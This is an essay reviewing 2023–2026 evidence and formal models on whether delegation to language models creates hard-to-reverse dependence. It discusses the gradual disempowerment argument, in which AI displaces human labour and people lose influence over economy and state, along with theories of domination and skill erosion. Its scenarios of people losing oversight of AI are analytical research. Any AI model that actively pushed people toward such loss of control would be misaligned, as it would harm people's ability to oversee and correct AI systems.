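# Is early delegation to language models turning into self-reinforcing dependence? The evidence from 2023 to 2026

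## Delegation, dependence and the gradual disempowerment argument

Large language models are programs trained on very large collections of text that can write, summarise, translate, answer questions and produce computer code. ChatGPT turned them into a mass product at the end of 2022. From 2023 onward, office workers and their employers began to delegate to them, which means giving a model a task or decision that a person would otherwise have handled. At first they delegated a paragraph or an email, and by 2026 sometimes a whole software change or a queue of billing complaints.

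A firm that stops doing a kind of work tends to lose the people who know how to do it, which gives it a reason to delegate more. Delegation to language models may instead be ordinary tool use, where people hand over work and take it back when the tool disappoints. It is hard to tell which is happening, because most of the available numbers measure something other than dependence.

### How much work people have handed over

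The longest official series comes from the US Census Bureau, which asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI. In September 2023, 3.7% said yes (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*), and by late 2025 about 10% did. In November 2025, the Bureau changed the question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to AI use in "any of its business functions". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, compares the two wordings and warns against treating the results as one continuous series. The measured share jumped to about 18% after the change, so a single chart from September 2023 to the present would considerably exaggerate the growth.

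Under the newer wording, AI use still rose clearly, from 17.3% of US employer businesses in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% at the start of October 2026, according to Census figures tabulated in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026). Among firms with 250 or more employees, Willison's running average had reached about 41% by then. The survey questions also count older technologies such as voice recognition as AI, so these figures don't measure the use of language models alone.

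Surveys of people give higher numbers and a better sense of how much people use AI. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 32% of US employees used AI at work a few times a week or more in August 2026, including 16% who used it daily. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week.

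*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed picture. Each worker in a US survey saw the ten most important tasks in their occupation and reported which ones they did and which of those they regularly used generative AI for. For two-fifths of the tasks, more than 20% of the workers who do the task use AI for it, but that share doesn't exceed 70% for any task. Bick and colleagues call this use "widespread but shallow", which seems right.

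All of that is use, which is broader than delegation. A worker who asks a model to check a paragraph has used it but delegated very little. The best data on the difference come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and so has an interest in the answer. Its recurring Economic Index draws on samples of customers' conversations. It counts a conversation as automation when the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no further input, and as augmentation when the two work on the task together. In the September 2025 edition, automation made up 77% of business use through the API (the channel by which a firm's own software sends work to the model), against about half of conversations on the chat site. The API figure needs some care because firms use that channel to build Claude into automatic processes, where there is usually nobody to collaborate with.

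The automated share has not risen steadily since then. In January 2026 Anthropic put augmentation at just over half of chat conversations. The March edition, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), reported that augmentation had risen slightly and that automation in the API data had dropped sharply. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were also less likely than newcomers to hand a task over outright. This fits poorly with any simple account in which delegation leads to more delegation, although long-time users are by definition the ones who stayed, and early adopters probably differ from other users in other ways too.

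However, how much people delegate also depends heavily on which product they use, and an employer can change that quickly. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) compared the same kinds of output across its products. A blog post or article took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat products. In Claude Code, a tool that carries out long jobs by itself, the median session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt. Claude Code sessions left more to the model's judgment overall, and about two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more of the same task.

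Firms describe a milder form of delegation. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a special supplement to the Census survey from the winter of 2025–26. Two thirds of the firms that used AI said it only helped with tasks rather than replacing them. Of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. Workers used AI most for writing and editing (85%), followed by information search (50%) and document analysis (47%). Only 2% of firms reported cutting jobs because of AI.

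Anthropic is an extreme case. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) counts the hours that AI agents (models that act over many steps without a person prompting each one) spend working interactively for the company's staff. By August 2026, those hours exceeded the employees' own by six to one. This ratio shouldn't be generalized to the wider economy, but it shows how far delegation can already go in a firm that wants it to.

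### Dependence, fallback capacity and the three-part test

A firm or worker is dependent on a model when doing without it would be much harder or more expensive than it was before they adopted it. This happens when the old way of working has itself become harder or more expensive, or is no longer possible. Losing the model's benefits is not in itself a sign of dependence, because anyone who gives up a useful tool loses its benefits. A firm keeps its old way of working available by maintaining fallback capacity, meaning the people, skills, procedures and suppliers that could do the work if the model failed or its vendor withdrew it.

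A ratchet is a process in which each step of delegation makes the next step likelier and the way back dearer. Three questions test for one:

1. Does use lower the capacity to do without?
2. Does the lowered capacity raise further use?
3. Does returning cost more than never having left?

A hypothetical manufacturer has two paralegals who draft its supplier contracts. It starts using a language model to write the drafts, which the paralegals check. One of them leaves, and the firm doesn't hire a replacement. The other now mostly reads drafts and hasn't written an indemnity clause from scratch in two years. Nobody has updated the contract templates. Using the model has clearly reduced the firm's ability to draft contracts without it.

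Suppose the firm then needs an unusual contract, for a joint venture with a foreign partner, that it would once have given to a person. If it uses the model because no one at the firm can draft such a contract any more, lost skill has increased its use of the model. If it uses the model because the latest version is good at joint ventures, use has grown for a reason unrelated to the lost skill. The firm might also send the contract to an outside law office, in which case the lost skill has raised its legal bills but not its use of the model. The first two cases produce the same rise on an adoption chart, which is why the middle question is the hardest of the three to answer with data.

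Suppose the vendor triples its price and the firm wants to return to hand drafting. Recruiting, training, rebuilding the templates and working through some slow months cost it $200,000. If keeping a second paralegal drafting by hand all along would have cost $120,000 more than the model did, the firm would have spent less by never delegating. If rebuilding costs only $40,000, delegating was a sensible choice that the firm can later reverse.

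Growing use is a ratchet only if the answer to all three questions is yes. For much self-reinforcing growth, the answer to the first is no. Bick and colleagues found that experience with generative AI in one area of work seems to promote its use in others. They suggest that workers make a one-time effort to learn the tool and then apply it wherever they can. In that case, use leads to more use without anyone losing a skill.

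### The gradual disempowerment argument

The example of a manufacturer's paralegals matters outside the firm mainly because it bears on a much larger argument. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) sets out the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as those systems stop needing human work. Unlike most earlier scenarios of AI catastrophe, this one requires neither deliberate misuse nor a system that abruptly seizes power.

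Economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems cannot run without people. Around 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and consumers, who mostly earn their money by working, account for around 70% of spending. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this unplanned influence may matter more than the deliberate kind, and that people overlook it "because we have never seen its absence".

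If AI replaces human labour, people have less influence over the economy and the state. Wages stop being households' main source of income, so what households want has less effect on what is produced. Strikes achieve nothing when nobody needs the workers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to give its citizens a say. None of this requires hostile AI. Where markets or governments already reward things that are bad for people, AI systems may also be better than people at earning those rewards.

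People would go along with gradual disempowerment because their individual incentives all favour relying on models, so each decision makes sense to whoever makes it. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses ground to a rival that doesn't. An expert takes years to train, while a second copy of a model needs only the computing power to run it. Employers face payroll taxes and labour law when they hire people, but few equivalents when they use models. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend the money on shaping policy and public opinion, which spreads the pressure beyond the economy.

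The last claim is that the loss could become "effectively irreversible". Past regimes seized property and revoked rights, but they still depended on people, and those that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this dependence. People who wanted to reverse the change would by then have lost the wages, votes and bargaining power they needed to do it.

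Critics dispute several of these steps, and the argument assumes AI that can outdo people across nearly all cognitive work. It is also about whole civilisations, so showing that one firm struggles to take back contract drafting would do little to establish it. Evidence that firms can reverse delegation would be more useful. If they can take work back cheaply whenever they like, society's need for human labour can recover too, and the step from "weakened" to "irreversible" looks much harder to justify.

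Kulveit and colleagues describe an incentive they call anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms and individuals invest less in human skills because they expect automation. This helps bring the automation about. A manufacturer, for example, might stop taking trainees because it assumes that a model will do all its drafting in three years, and a student who has heard the same forecast might choose another career. Three years later, few people would be able to draft, and the firm would have little choice but to use the model, even if it turned out worse than everyone had expected.

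Under competitive pressure, the first incentive on the paper's list, a firm may keep all its skills but be unable to return to hand work without losing customers. Anticipatory disinvestment reduces the fallback capacity, so it is the closest thing in the paper to a ratchet. It fits the first question of the test only loosely, because the *expectation* of use is enough to lower capacity.

Kulveit and colleagues' case for anticipatory disinvestment is a single paragraph of reasoning, with no measurements. The expectations it requires do exist. Nine in ten of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed saw no effect of AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years, yet on average they expected it to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three. Their employees expected a rise of 0.5%. A 0.7% cut is small and would hardly justify closing a training programme. Claude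 users, who are much keener on AI than the public, were more pessimistic about junior staff. In Anthropic's June survey, more than a third of them put the chance of a junior colleague losing their job within a year above 60%. In interviews at 58 companies for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people described few layoffs but reduced hiring. That pattern fits anticipatory disinvestment, but it fits equally well with firms already getting more done per person and needing fewer new employees.

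### Three claims that people run together

Much of the public argument conflates the claims that delegation is growing, that it is hard to reverse, and that it reduces people's influence. The Census and Gallup figures support the first claim, at least in that use is growing, but they provide almost no evidence for or against the other two.

To find out whether delegation is hard to reverse, researchers have to observe attempts to reverse it or measure how well people can still work without the model. Usage levels don't show this, because a firm can double its use of a model and remain fully able to work without it, or keep its use flat while its last competent drafter retires. In Anthropic's June survey, the heaviest delegators reported learning as much as everyone else, but these were self-assessments, and Anthropic concedes that the data "do not rule out skill erosion".

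A firm can keep its influence over decisions after delegation becomes hard to reverse, or lose that influence while delegation is still easy to reverse. The manufacturer might depend on the model because it can no longer draft a contract by hand, while its managers still decide whom to sign with and on what terms. Or the managers might approve whatever the model proposes without reading it, and so decide very little, even though a full legal department could take over tomorrow. On this second worry, Wilmers and colleagues report that even Anthropic's non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce.

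## When dependence on a technology is ordinary and when it takes away control

A long power cut would hurt a modern city far more than the lack of electricity hurt the same city in 1850, when no lifts, water pumps or hospitals relied on it. People depend on writing and antibiotics in much the same way, and few would say that this dependence has disempowered them. Dependence on language models could turn out to be just as harmless.

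### The case that AI is more of the same

People have always relied on what other people know. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he could use the word "elm" without being able to tell an elm from a beech, because botanists and foresters could. Appiah, in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, cites this example and argues that human ability lies in networks of people as well as in individuals. Nobody can make a pencil alone, because it takes foresters, miners, chemists and others. On this view, asking a model about a tax rule is much like asking an accountant.

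In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that a tool can be part of a person's mind. Their example was Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to know in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memory. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, his reliance on it is no more worrying than anyone's reliance on their own memory. But Otto always has the notebook with him, and he wrote the entries himself. A language model doesn't fit this description well, because a company trained it and can replace it.

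Many skills are also not worth keeping. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king warns that writing will make people forgetful. Appiah concedes that the king was partly right, since bards no longer needed to memorize epics, but says writing also made jurisprudence, reliable history and science possible. He thinks most deskilling (the loss of a skill through lack of practice) is benign in the long run.

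Appiah cites a study in which doctors who had been using AI to find polyps became worse at finding them unaided, by six percentage points. Pooled data from 24,000 patients showed that AI assistance raised detection by roughly 20%, so he thinks it would be irresponsible for doctors to refuse the help out of pride. That seems right as long as the AI is available and works. The loss appears when doctors work without it, so the size of the risk depends on how often they will have to.

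### The case that it differs

Kulveit and colleagues contrast AI with the calculator, which took over arithmetic while its users still had to understand what to calculate and why. AI systems can increasingly take over that part too. Someone comparing two mortgages with a calculator has to work out that the fees matter as well as the interest rate. With a language model, they can upload both offers and ask which one to sign. If the model misses an early-repayment charge, they may never learn that they should have checked for one.

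The contrast concerns what people *can* hand over, and most firms that use AI still say it only helps with tasks. But the possibility is new, because with earlier tools users decided for themselves when to use them and when to stop.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that people could safely lose a narrow skill when the machine that replaced it was dependable. Language models can weaken reasoning, writing and judgement together, and they aren't reliably correct across all of these. Models have improved a good deal since 2025, so reliability is less of a concern, but they can still weaken several skills at once.

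Better models may even leave users less prepared to take over from them. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a system does more, and are less prepared when they have to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this to AI agents and adds that some users may never acquire the knowledge they would need to take over.

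The philosopher Shannon Vallor has a similar worry about ethics, which she calls moral deskilling. People learn good moral judgement by practising it, so a technology that removes opportunities to practise can weaken it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) is more hopeful, suggesting that delegating technical tasks could free people to exercise judgement, so that they lose one kind of skill but gain a more valuable one. This might happen, but only if people keep making the judgements themselves, and the mortgage example shows how easily they could delegate those too.

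### Dependence, power and domination

Dependence also gives somebody power. The sociologist Richard Emerson set out the standard account of this in 1962. In Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, the dependence of one party on another rises with how much it wants what the other provides, and falls with how easily it can get the same thing elsewhere. Power is the amount of resistance that one party could overcome in the other. Emerson then equates the two:

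$$P_{ab} = D_{ba}$$

A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. A usually needs something from B too, which gives B some power over A, and the difference between the two is A's power advantage. A bank may depend heavily on a model vendor and still have some power over it as one of its largest customers, while a freelance translator has none. The weaker party can improve its position by caring less about what the stronger party offers, finding another source, or becoming more valuable to the stronger party. It can also join with others so that the stronger party has no alternative to dealing with them, as workers do when they form a union.

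Emerson's theory measures power but doesn't explain when it is objectionable. Philip Pettit and other republican philosophers (the name has nothing to do with the US party) object to power that dominates, because they define freedom as the absence of domination. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) uses Pettit's definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices "with impunity and at will", even if it never does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of a slave whose master is kind and mostly leaves him alone. The slave is better off than one with a cruel master, but he is still dominated because his master could interfere at any time.

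*Friendly AI will still be our master* draws the most radical conclusion from this, that a superintelligent AI would dominate people even if it were entirely benevolent. Critics of the republican view reply that it implies that domination is everywhere, since any strong neighbour *could* knock you down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) calls this the problem of "cheap domination". One remedy is to count only power that nobody can check or punish. Another is to ask how hard it would be to leave, because a worker who can easily find an equally good job doesn't depend much on the current boss.

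*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led paper that shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, gives a definition written specifically for AI that doesn't include power. It calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. Under this definition, losing a skill disempowers someone only when they needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on their values, so losing the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining GPS doesn't count.

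This restriction is useful, but it leaves a gap because someone who relies on a model for every decision isn't disempowered under this definition if the model happens to serve them well. Pettit would also consider who could later change the model.

### Six criteria

Taken together, these arguments suggest six things to check.

One test of whether dependence on a technology takes away control is whether a substitute exists and how hard it is to switch to it. Whether a substitute is good depends on what has gone wrong. A rival vendor's model is a good substitute if the problem is price, but a poor one if both models make the same mistakes.

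Control also depends on whether users can tell when the tool fails. Everybody notices a power cut, but a wrong translation can read as smoothly as a right one. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of cancer specialists who used an AI system to plan radiation treatment. Planning became 15% faster and the specialists grew more confident. After a few months, some made remarks such as "I've no idea why the AI suggested it, but I accept it anyway." These reports come from one hospital system and don't establish that treatment got worse, but they suggest that experts can stop checking the AI's work while measured performance improves.

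Some people must still be able to do the work without the technology, but not every user needs to. The US Naval Academy brought back basic celestial navigation out of concern about GPS jamming, and Appiah points out that a few competent sailors may be enough to steady a fleet. The number needed depends on the work, since a handful of good translators could not take over a whole country's translation.

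It also matters who can change or withdraw the tool, and what constrains them. Republican political theorists disagree about which constraints are enough. Some accept publicly known and reliably enforced rules, while others require that the people affected share in control. A vendor that can alter a model whenever it likes, with no duty to its users, meets neither requirement.

In Emerson's second equation, the dependent party's bargaining power equals the other side's dependence on it. If the other side still needs its money, labour or votes, the dependent party can demand better terms even when it can't leave. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose this kind of influence.

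The last test is whether people are losing the skill they need to oversee the tool. Drivers don't need to know how to repair an engine to notice that the car has stopped, but an editor who can no longer follow an argument can't tell when a model has got one wrong. Users who can spot failures today may still be losing the ability to do so, so this has to be checked separately. AI researchers have paid little attention to this loss of skill. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences and found none on deskilling.

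### Three cases

Three hypothetical cases illustrate dependence on a technology: a frozen-food company that buys power from the grid, a freelance translator who edits a model's drafts, and a benefits agency that uses a model to assess disability claims. The agency's experienced assessors have left, and the remaining staff approve the model's assessments but cannot check them.

| | Company on grid power | Translator using a model | Agency using a model |
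|---|---|---|---|
| Does a substitute exist? | Only for a while, from a generator | Yes: other models, or translating unaided | Other models, but no capable staff |
| Can users tell when it fails? | Immediately | Mostly | Rarely |
| Does fallback capacity survive? | Yes, among grid engineers | Yes, with practice | No |
| Who can change or withdraw it? | A regulated utility | The vendor | The vendor, within its contract |
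| Does the dependent party keep bargaining power? | Some, through the regulator | Less than before | The agency has some, claimants very little |
| Is the lost skill needed for oversight? | No | Yes, if it fades | Yes |

The frozen-food company is the most dependent of the three in the everyday sense, since its stock will spoil if the power stays off. But its dependence is still ordinary, because the company knows at once when something is wrong, engineers know how to fix it, and the utility can't cut off customers just because it dislikes them. If a minister could switch off the power to any business that criticised the government, the minister would dominate the company, even though the technology and the company's need for it would be the same.

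The translator can still translate, and controls what goes into the finished text. The main loss is bargaining power. Communications of the ACM describes how people with little training can do the same work with AI, which drives down wages. Clients who can hire such people will pay less for an expert, and a translator who refuses to use the model may be too slow to compete at the new price. It is less clear whether anyone *dominates* the translator. Most republican theorists say that only agents can dominate, and here no particular client or vendor sets the price. Others, following the nineteenth-century labour movement or Marx, think that a market can dominate people who cannot realistically refuse its terms.

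The agency has lost control. Its officials can legally overrule any assessment, but they don't know which ones to overrule. A claimant who is wrongly refused can appeal, but whoever hears the appeal will look at the same assessment and understand it no better. A second model would help only if someone could judge which model was right when the two disagreed.

Automated decisions might in principle make claimants freer. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose argument Hamilton discusses, point out that an algorithm has no will of its own to impose and leaves less room for an official's mood or prejudice. But they also require that the people affected can challenge its decisions, and in this agency challenges have no effect.

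The agency falls short mainly on two of the criteria, detecting failure and keeping the skill needed for oversight. These seem more important than the others, because people who can't see that a tool is failing have no reason to switch to a substitute, use their fallback capacity or bargain for something better. Both are also fairly easy to protect if an organisation starts early. The agency could have kept a few assessors to decide a random sample of claims without seeing the model's answers, then compared their decisions with the model's.

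### Choosing to depend

People may reasonably choose to depend on something. A small-business owner who hates bookkeeping can hand it to a model, let the skill fade and spend the time on customers. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone else isn't disempowering in itself. Feminist critics of republicanism make the related point that people who depend on a kind and competent carer aren't wronged just because the carer has more power than they do.

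Pettit's example shows when such a choice is compatible with freedom. Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can interfere with what she does, but he doesn't dominate her, because he acts on her instructions and she can end the arrangement.

The bookkeeping case is close to this as long as the owner would notice serious errors and could hire a bookkeeper at a normal price. The translator has less choice, since the alternative is to lose clients. The agency chose for the claimants, but it may not have had much of a choice itself. Its managers may only have decided, several times, not to replace someone who was leaving, without ever deciding to give up the ability to assess claims. Andrea can have her keys back in a day, whereas the agency would have to find and train new assessors, with hardly anyone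 left to teach them.

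## Models of how reliance becomes hard to reverse

A system has hysteresis if it doesn't return to its old state when the cause of a change goes away. For example, an iron nail becomes magnetic when current flows through a coil of wire around it, and it stays slightly magnetic after the current stops. Removing the remaining magnetism requires running current the other way.

The benefits agency may be in a similar position. Suppose it started using AI at $1 million a year, and would have kept its human assessors if the price had been above $2 million. Years later, the price rises to $3 million. The agency would prefer to have human assessors, but they have left, so it keeps paying, and might do so until the price reached $5 million. At any price between $2 million and $5 million, whether the agency uses AI depends on whether it was already using it.

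In 2026, several researchers built mathematical models of whether reliance on AI could become hard to reverse for individuals or whole populations of workers. Most of the models assume that using AI makes people less able to do without it, then derive answers to the other two questions of the three-part test. They can show what conditions a ratchet would require, but not that one exists.

### Two stable states

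Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, consider a large population of people who all do the same kind of task. Each person either works alone or uses AI. Those who work alone earn more the more skilled they are:

$$\pi_H = b_h s$$

Here $s$ is a person's unaided skill, which is at most 1, and $b_h$ is the value of an expert's unaided work. In the simplest version, those who use AI all earn the same:

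$$\pi_A = b_a - cx$$

The benefit of AI is $b_a$, and $x$ is the share of people who use it. The term $cx$ is the loss from crowding. AI-assisted outputs tend to resemble one another, so an AI-written slogan is worth less when every competitor has one too.

Skill changes with practice:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \begin{cases} \varepsilon(1-s) & \text{when working alone} \\ \varepsilon(\eta-s) & \text{when using AI} \end{cases}$$

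A person's skill moves towards its maximum when they work alone and towards a floor, $\eta$, when they use AI. The constant $\varepsilon$ sets the speed of both changes. From time to time, each person looks at someone else and may copy their way of working, with a higher chance if the other person earns more. People also switch between working alone and using AI at random, at a low rate $m$.

Once skills have settled, the average skill in the population is $1-(1-\eta)x$. If everyone who works alone has roughly this average skill, the advantage of using AI over working alone is

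$$b_a - b_h + \Gamma x, \qquad \Gamma = b_h(1-\eta) - c$$

When more people use AI, average skill falls, which makes working alone less rewarding. Crowding also increases, which makes using AI less rewarding. $\Gamma$ is positive when the loss of skill has the larger effect, and each new user then makes AI relatively more attractive to everyone else. Frigerio and colleagues show that two stable states can exist if $\Gamma > 8m$, where $m$ is the rate of random switching between using AI and working alone. One state has little AI use and high skill, and the other has a lot of AI use and low skill. Random switching has to be rare because it keeps moving people from the majority to the minority, and enough of it merges the two states into one.

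In the main example, an expert's unaided work is worth 1, skill can fall to zero, the crowding cost is 0.25 and $m$ is 0.002. $\Gamma$ is therefore 0.75, far above the required 0.016. If the benefit of AI is 0.6 and nobody else uses it, a lone AI user earns 0.6 while unaided experts earn 1, so the experts have little reason to copy the AI user. If everybody uses AI, each person earns 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35, but anyone who tried working alone would have no skill and earn nothing. Everybody therefore stays with AI, although they would earn almost three times as much if nobody had started. The tipping point between the two states is about 53% adoption.

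Suppose the benefit of AI slowly rises from a low level. Adoption grows gradually to about 5%, then jumps to more than 99% when the benefit passes about 0.925. If the benefit then falls back to 0.9, or even to 0.6, hardly anyone stops using AI. People return to working alone only when the benefit falls below about 0.325.

### People who keep their skills weaken the trap

This example exaggerates the effect because everyone who works alone in it has the population's average skill. People who keep working alone will retain more of their skill than AI users do. When Frigerio and colleagues simulated 4,000 people and tracked each person's skill separately, adoption jumped at about 0.96 and reversed at about 0.79. In that simulation, an AI user who looks at a colleague working alone sees someone who is good at the job, which makes working alone look more attractive.

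The size of this correction depends on how fast skills change compared with how often people switch between working alone and using AI. Frigerio and colleagues call this ratio $\rho$, and it reduces the effect of skill loss:

$$\Gamma_{\text{eff}} = \frac{b_h(1-\eta)}{1+\rho} - c$$

The narrower range comes from a $\rho$ of about 1. In the same example, hysteresis disappears when $\rho$ reaches about 2.8, which happens when people keep to one way of working for about four times as long as an unpractised skill takes to halve. For instance, if translators lose half their skill after two months without practice and typically keep to one way of working for more than eight months, the population has only one stable state.

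However, the population then tends to split into experts and people who depend on AI. At $\rho = 1$, the gap in average skill between the two groups is already half the full range. This split is probably better for society's fallback capacity than everyone being mediocre, since some people can still do the work well, but it doesn't help the dependent group much unless the experts have time to take over their work or teach them.

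Frigerio and colleagues also find that AI with more varied output would be harder to give up, because varied output reduces the crowding cost, which holds back adoption. When they reduce this cost from 0.25 to 0.10, the benefit at which people adopt AI barely changes, but the benefit at which they give it up drops from 0.79 to 0.65.

### What it takes to go back

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, studies a very similar model and looks more closely at the return to unaided work. The basic version leaves out crowding and random switching. The value of unaided work equals the worker's skill, and the value of AI-assisted work is $b$. A lone AI user among experts attracts enough imitators for AI use to spread only if $b$ is above 1, the value of unaided expert work.

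To model how a population could stop relying on AI, Lambiotte considers one person who stops using it while everyone else continues. This person starts with no skill and earns almost nothing. After practicing for a time $t$, their skill is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the rate of relearning. Meanwhile, they can see AI users earning more and may go back to using AI. Some AI users may also copy them, again starting with no skill. Like an infection, the change spreads only if each person who stops using AI is copied by more than one other person, on average, before going back.

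Lambiotte shows that this happens when the holdout's skill, averaged over the whole time they hold out, is greater than $b$. If earnings have only a weak influence on whom people copy, the threshold has a simple form:

$$\theta^* = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}$$

At the default $\rho$ of 0.4, this gives 0.29, and with the stronger influence that Lambiotte uses in the simulations, it gives 0.32. A population of experts therefore adopts AI when its payoff is above 1, but a reliant population returns to expertise only when that payoff falls below about 0.32.

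The return threshold depends on how quickly people relearn. Doubling the speed of relearning raises it from 0.32 to 0.49, because holdouts become worth copying before they lose patience. The speed at which people *lose* skill has no effect on the threshold, because their skill is already gone by the time everyone relies on AI. Faster loss does make it easier to fall into reliance. With $b$ at 0.6, quadrupling the speed of skill loss lowers the tipping point from 71% adoption to 48%.

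Lambiotte concludes that training for people who return to unaided work would make reliance easier to reverse, while AI tools that keep users mentally engaged would only delay the loss of skill. Frigerio and colleagues think such tools could remove the trap entirely. They disagree because Frigerio and colleagues assume that practice during AI use raises the minimum level to which skill can fall, whereas Lambiotte assumes that it slows the fall towards zero. It therefore matters whether the skills of long-term AI users level off.

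Average skill is a poor guide to whether a population can return to working without AI. Suppose 70 out of 100 people use AI, and 60 of the 100 are experts while the other 40 have no skill. Lambiotte's simulations imply that a large population with these proportions goes back to working alone if all 30 non-users are experts, along with 30 of the AI users. If only 6 of the non-users are experts, along with 54 of the AI users, everyone ends up using AI. Adoption and average skill are the same in both cases, but the outcomes differ because people judge unaided work by how well the non-users are doing. Colleagues can't see an AI user's expertise, and it fades while it isn't in use. In these simulations, a unit of skill affects the outcome about three times as much when a non-user has it as when an AI user does.

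A temporarily low price can also have permanent effects. Lambiotte adds some random switching to the model so that there are always a few AI users to copy. Each simulated population starts out mostly working alone, with the benefit of AI at 0.6. The benefit then rises to 1.2, as it might if a vendor sold its product at a loss, and later returns to 0.6. All 20 populations went back to working alone when the increase lasted 15 time units, but none did when it lasted 17.

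If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 17 time units is about four months. But on that timescale they also lose most of their skill in just over a month, which is very fast for a profession that takes years to learn. For skills that fade slowly, the low price would presumably have to last much longer. In the simulations, it had to last more than three times as long at the slowest rate of skill loss Lambiotte tried as at the fastest.

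### One person and a changing habit

Imitation isn't necessary for this kind of trap. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a single learner who delegates a share $p$ of similar tasks to AI. The learner gains skill by doing the other tasks and loses skill by delegating. If the share never changes, skill settles at

$$\theta = \frac{1-p}{1-p+\Delta p}$$

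where $\Delta$ is the strength of decay relative to learning. With $\Delta$ at 2, a student who always delegates half of the exercises ends up with a third of full skill, regardless of how skilled they were at the start. If they cut down to a fifth, they end up with two thirds. They lose some skill by delegating, but they can always get it back by delegating less.

If a learner delegates more when AI does better than they do and less when it does worse, two outcomes are possible. Suppose Ana and Ben both start with a skill of 0.5, equal to the AI's. Ana delegates 30% of her exercises, which leaves enough practice for her to improve. She overtakes the AI, so she delegates less and improves further, until she has full skill and delegates nothing. Ben delegates 40%. His skill falls below the AI's, so he delegates more, until he has no skill and delegates everything. Students who start at this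 skill level end up like Ana if they initially delegate less than a third of their exercises, and like Ben if they delegate more. If a teacher fixed the share of exercises done unaided, falling skill would no longer lead to more delegation, though students would still lose some skill.

Huang and Vishnoi show that better AI increases the range of starting points that lead to Ben's outcome. Better AI also makes the problem harder to notice, because weak learners get better results with it at first. They prove that anyone who starts worse than the AI and delegates will eventually perform worse than if they had never used it. But this result requires that a learner without AI would eventually outperform the AI, which people can no longer do at many tasks.

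In one of several variations they try, learners pick up some skill from reading the AI's answers. The bad outcome is then less bad, because skill settles above zero, but there are still two outcomes. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, gives this kind of learning a larger role. In that model, people who become competent before they start using a tool can stay competent if they can see how it works and learn from it. Abacus experts, for example, can keep calculating on an imagined abacus. A sufficiently opaque tool erodes competence however skilled the user is, and Krakauer counts AI as opaque. That judgment seems too hasty for language models, which can explain a solution step by step if the user asks, though users may not ask.

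### A capability threshold and a race to delegate

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, argue that small improvements in AI could cause a sudden collapse in human skill. The name comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise predator and prey populations. In their simulations, people keep more than 80% of their capability as long as AI scores below 0.80 relative to human experts. At 0.85 they keep 59%, and at 0.90 only 16%. Park and colleagues estimate from benchmarks that GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023, although they acknowledge that benchmarks may overstate what AI can do in practice.

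Park and colleagues also assume that people need some skill to gain more, so in their model someone with no skill learns about 25 times more slowly than someone with half of full skill. They conclude that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Their results fall far short of supporting this. When they vary how much ability to relearn survives, recovery takes between 28 and 78 of the model's time units, and nobody has measured how long a unit would be for a whole society.

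Their results on compulsory practice are also less encouraging than they sound. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI "preserves 92% more capability", but this means people keep 31% of their full capability instead of 16%. Even when the requirement is 40%, they keep only about half.

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes a trap that people can fall into without losing any skill. Two consultants can each check AI output or pass it straight to clients. They are both better off if both check than if neither does, but each can gain by skipping the checks and finishing sooner, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Hila argues that careful users will be drawn into careless delegation once most others skip the checks. Kulveit and colleagues raise a similar concern about firms under competitive pressure.

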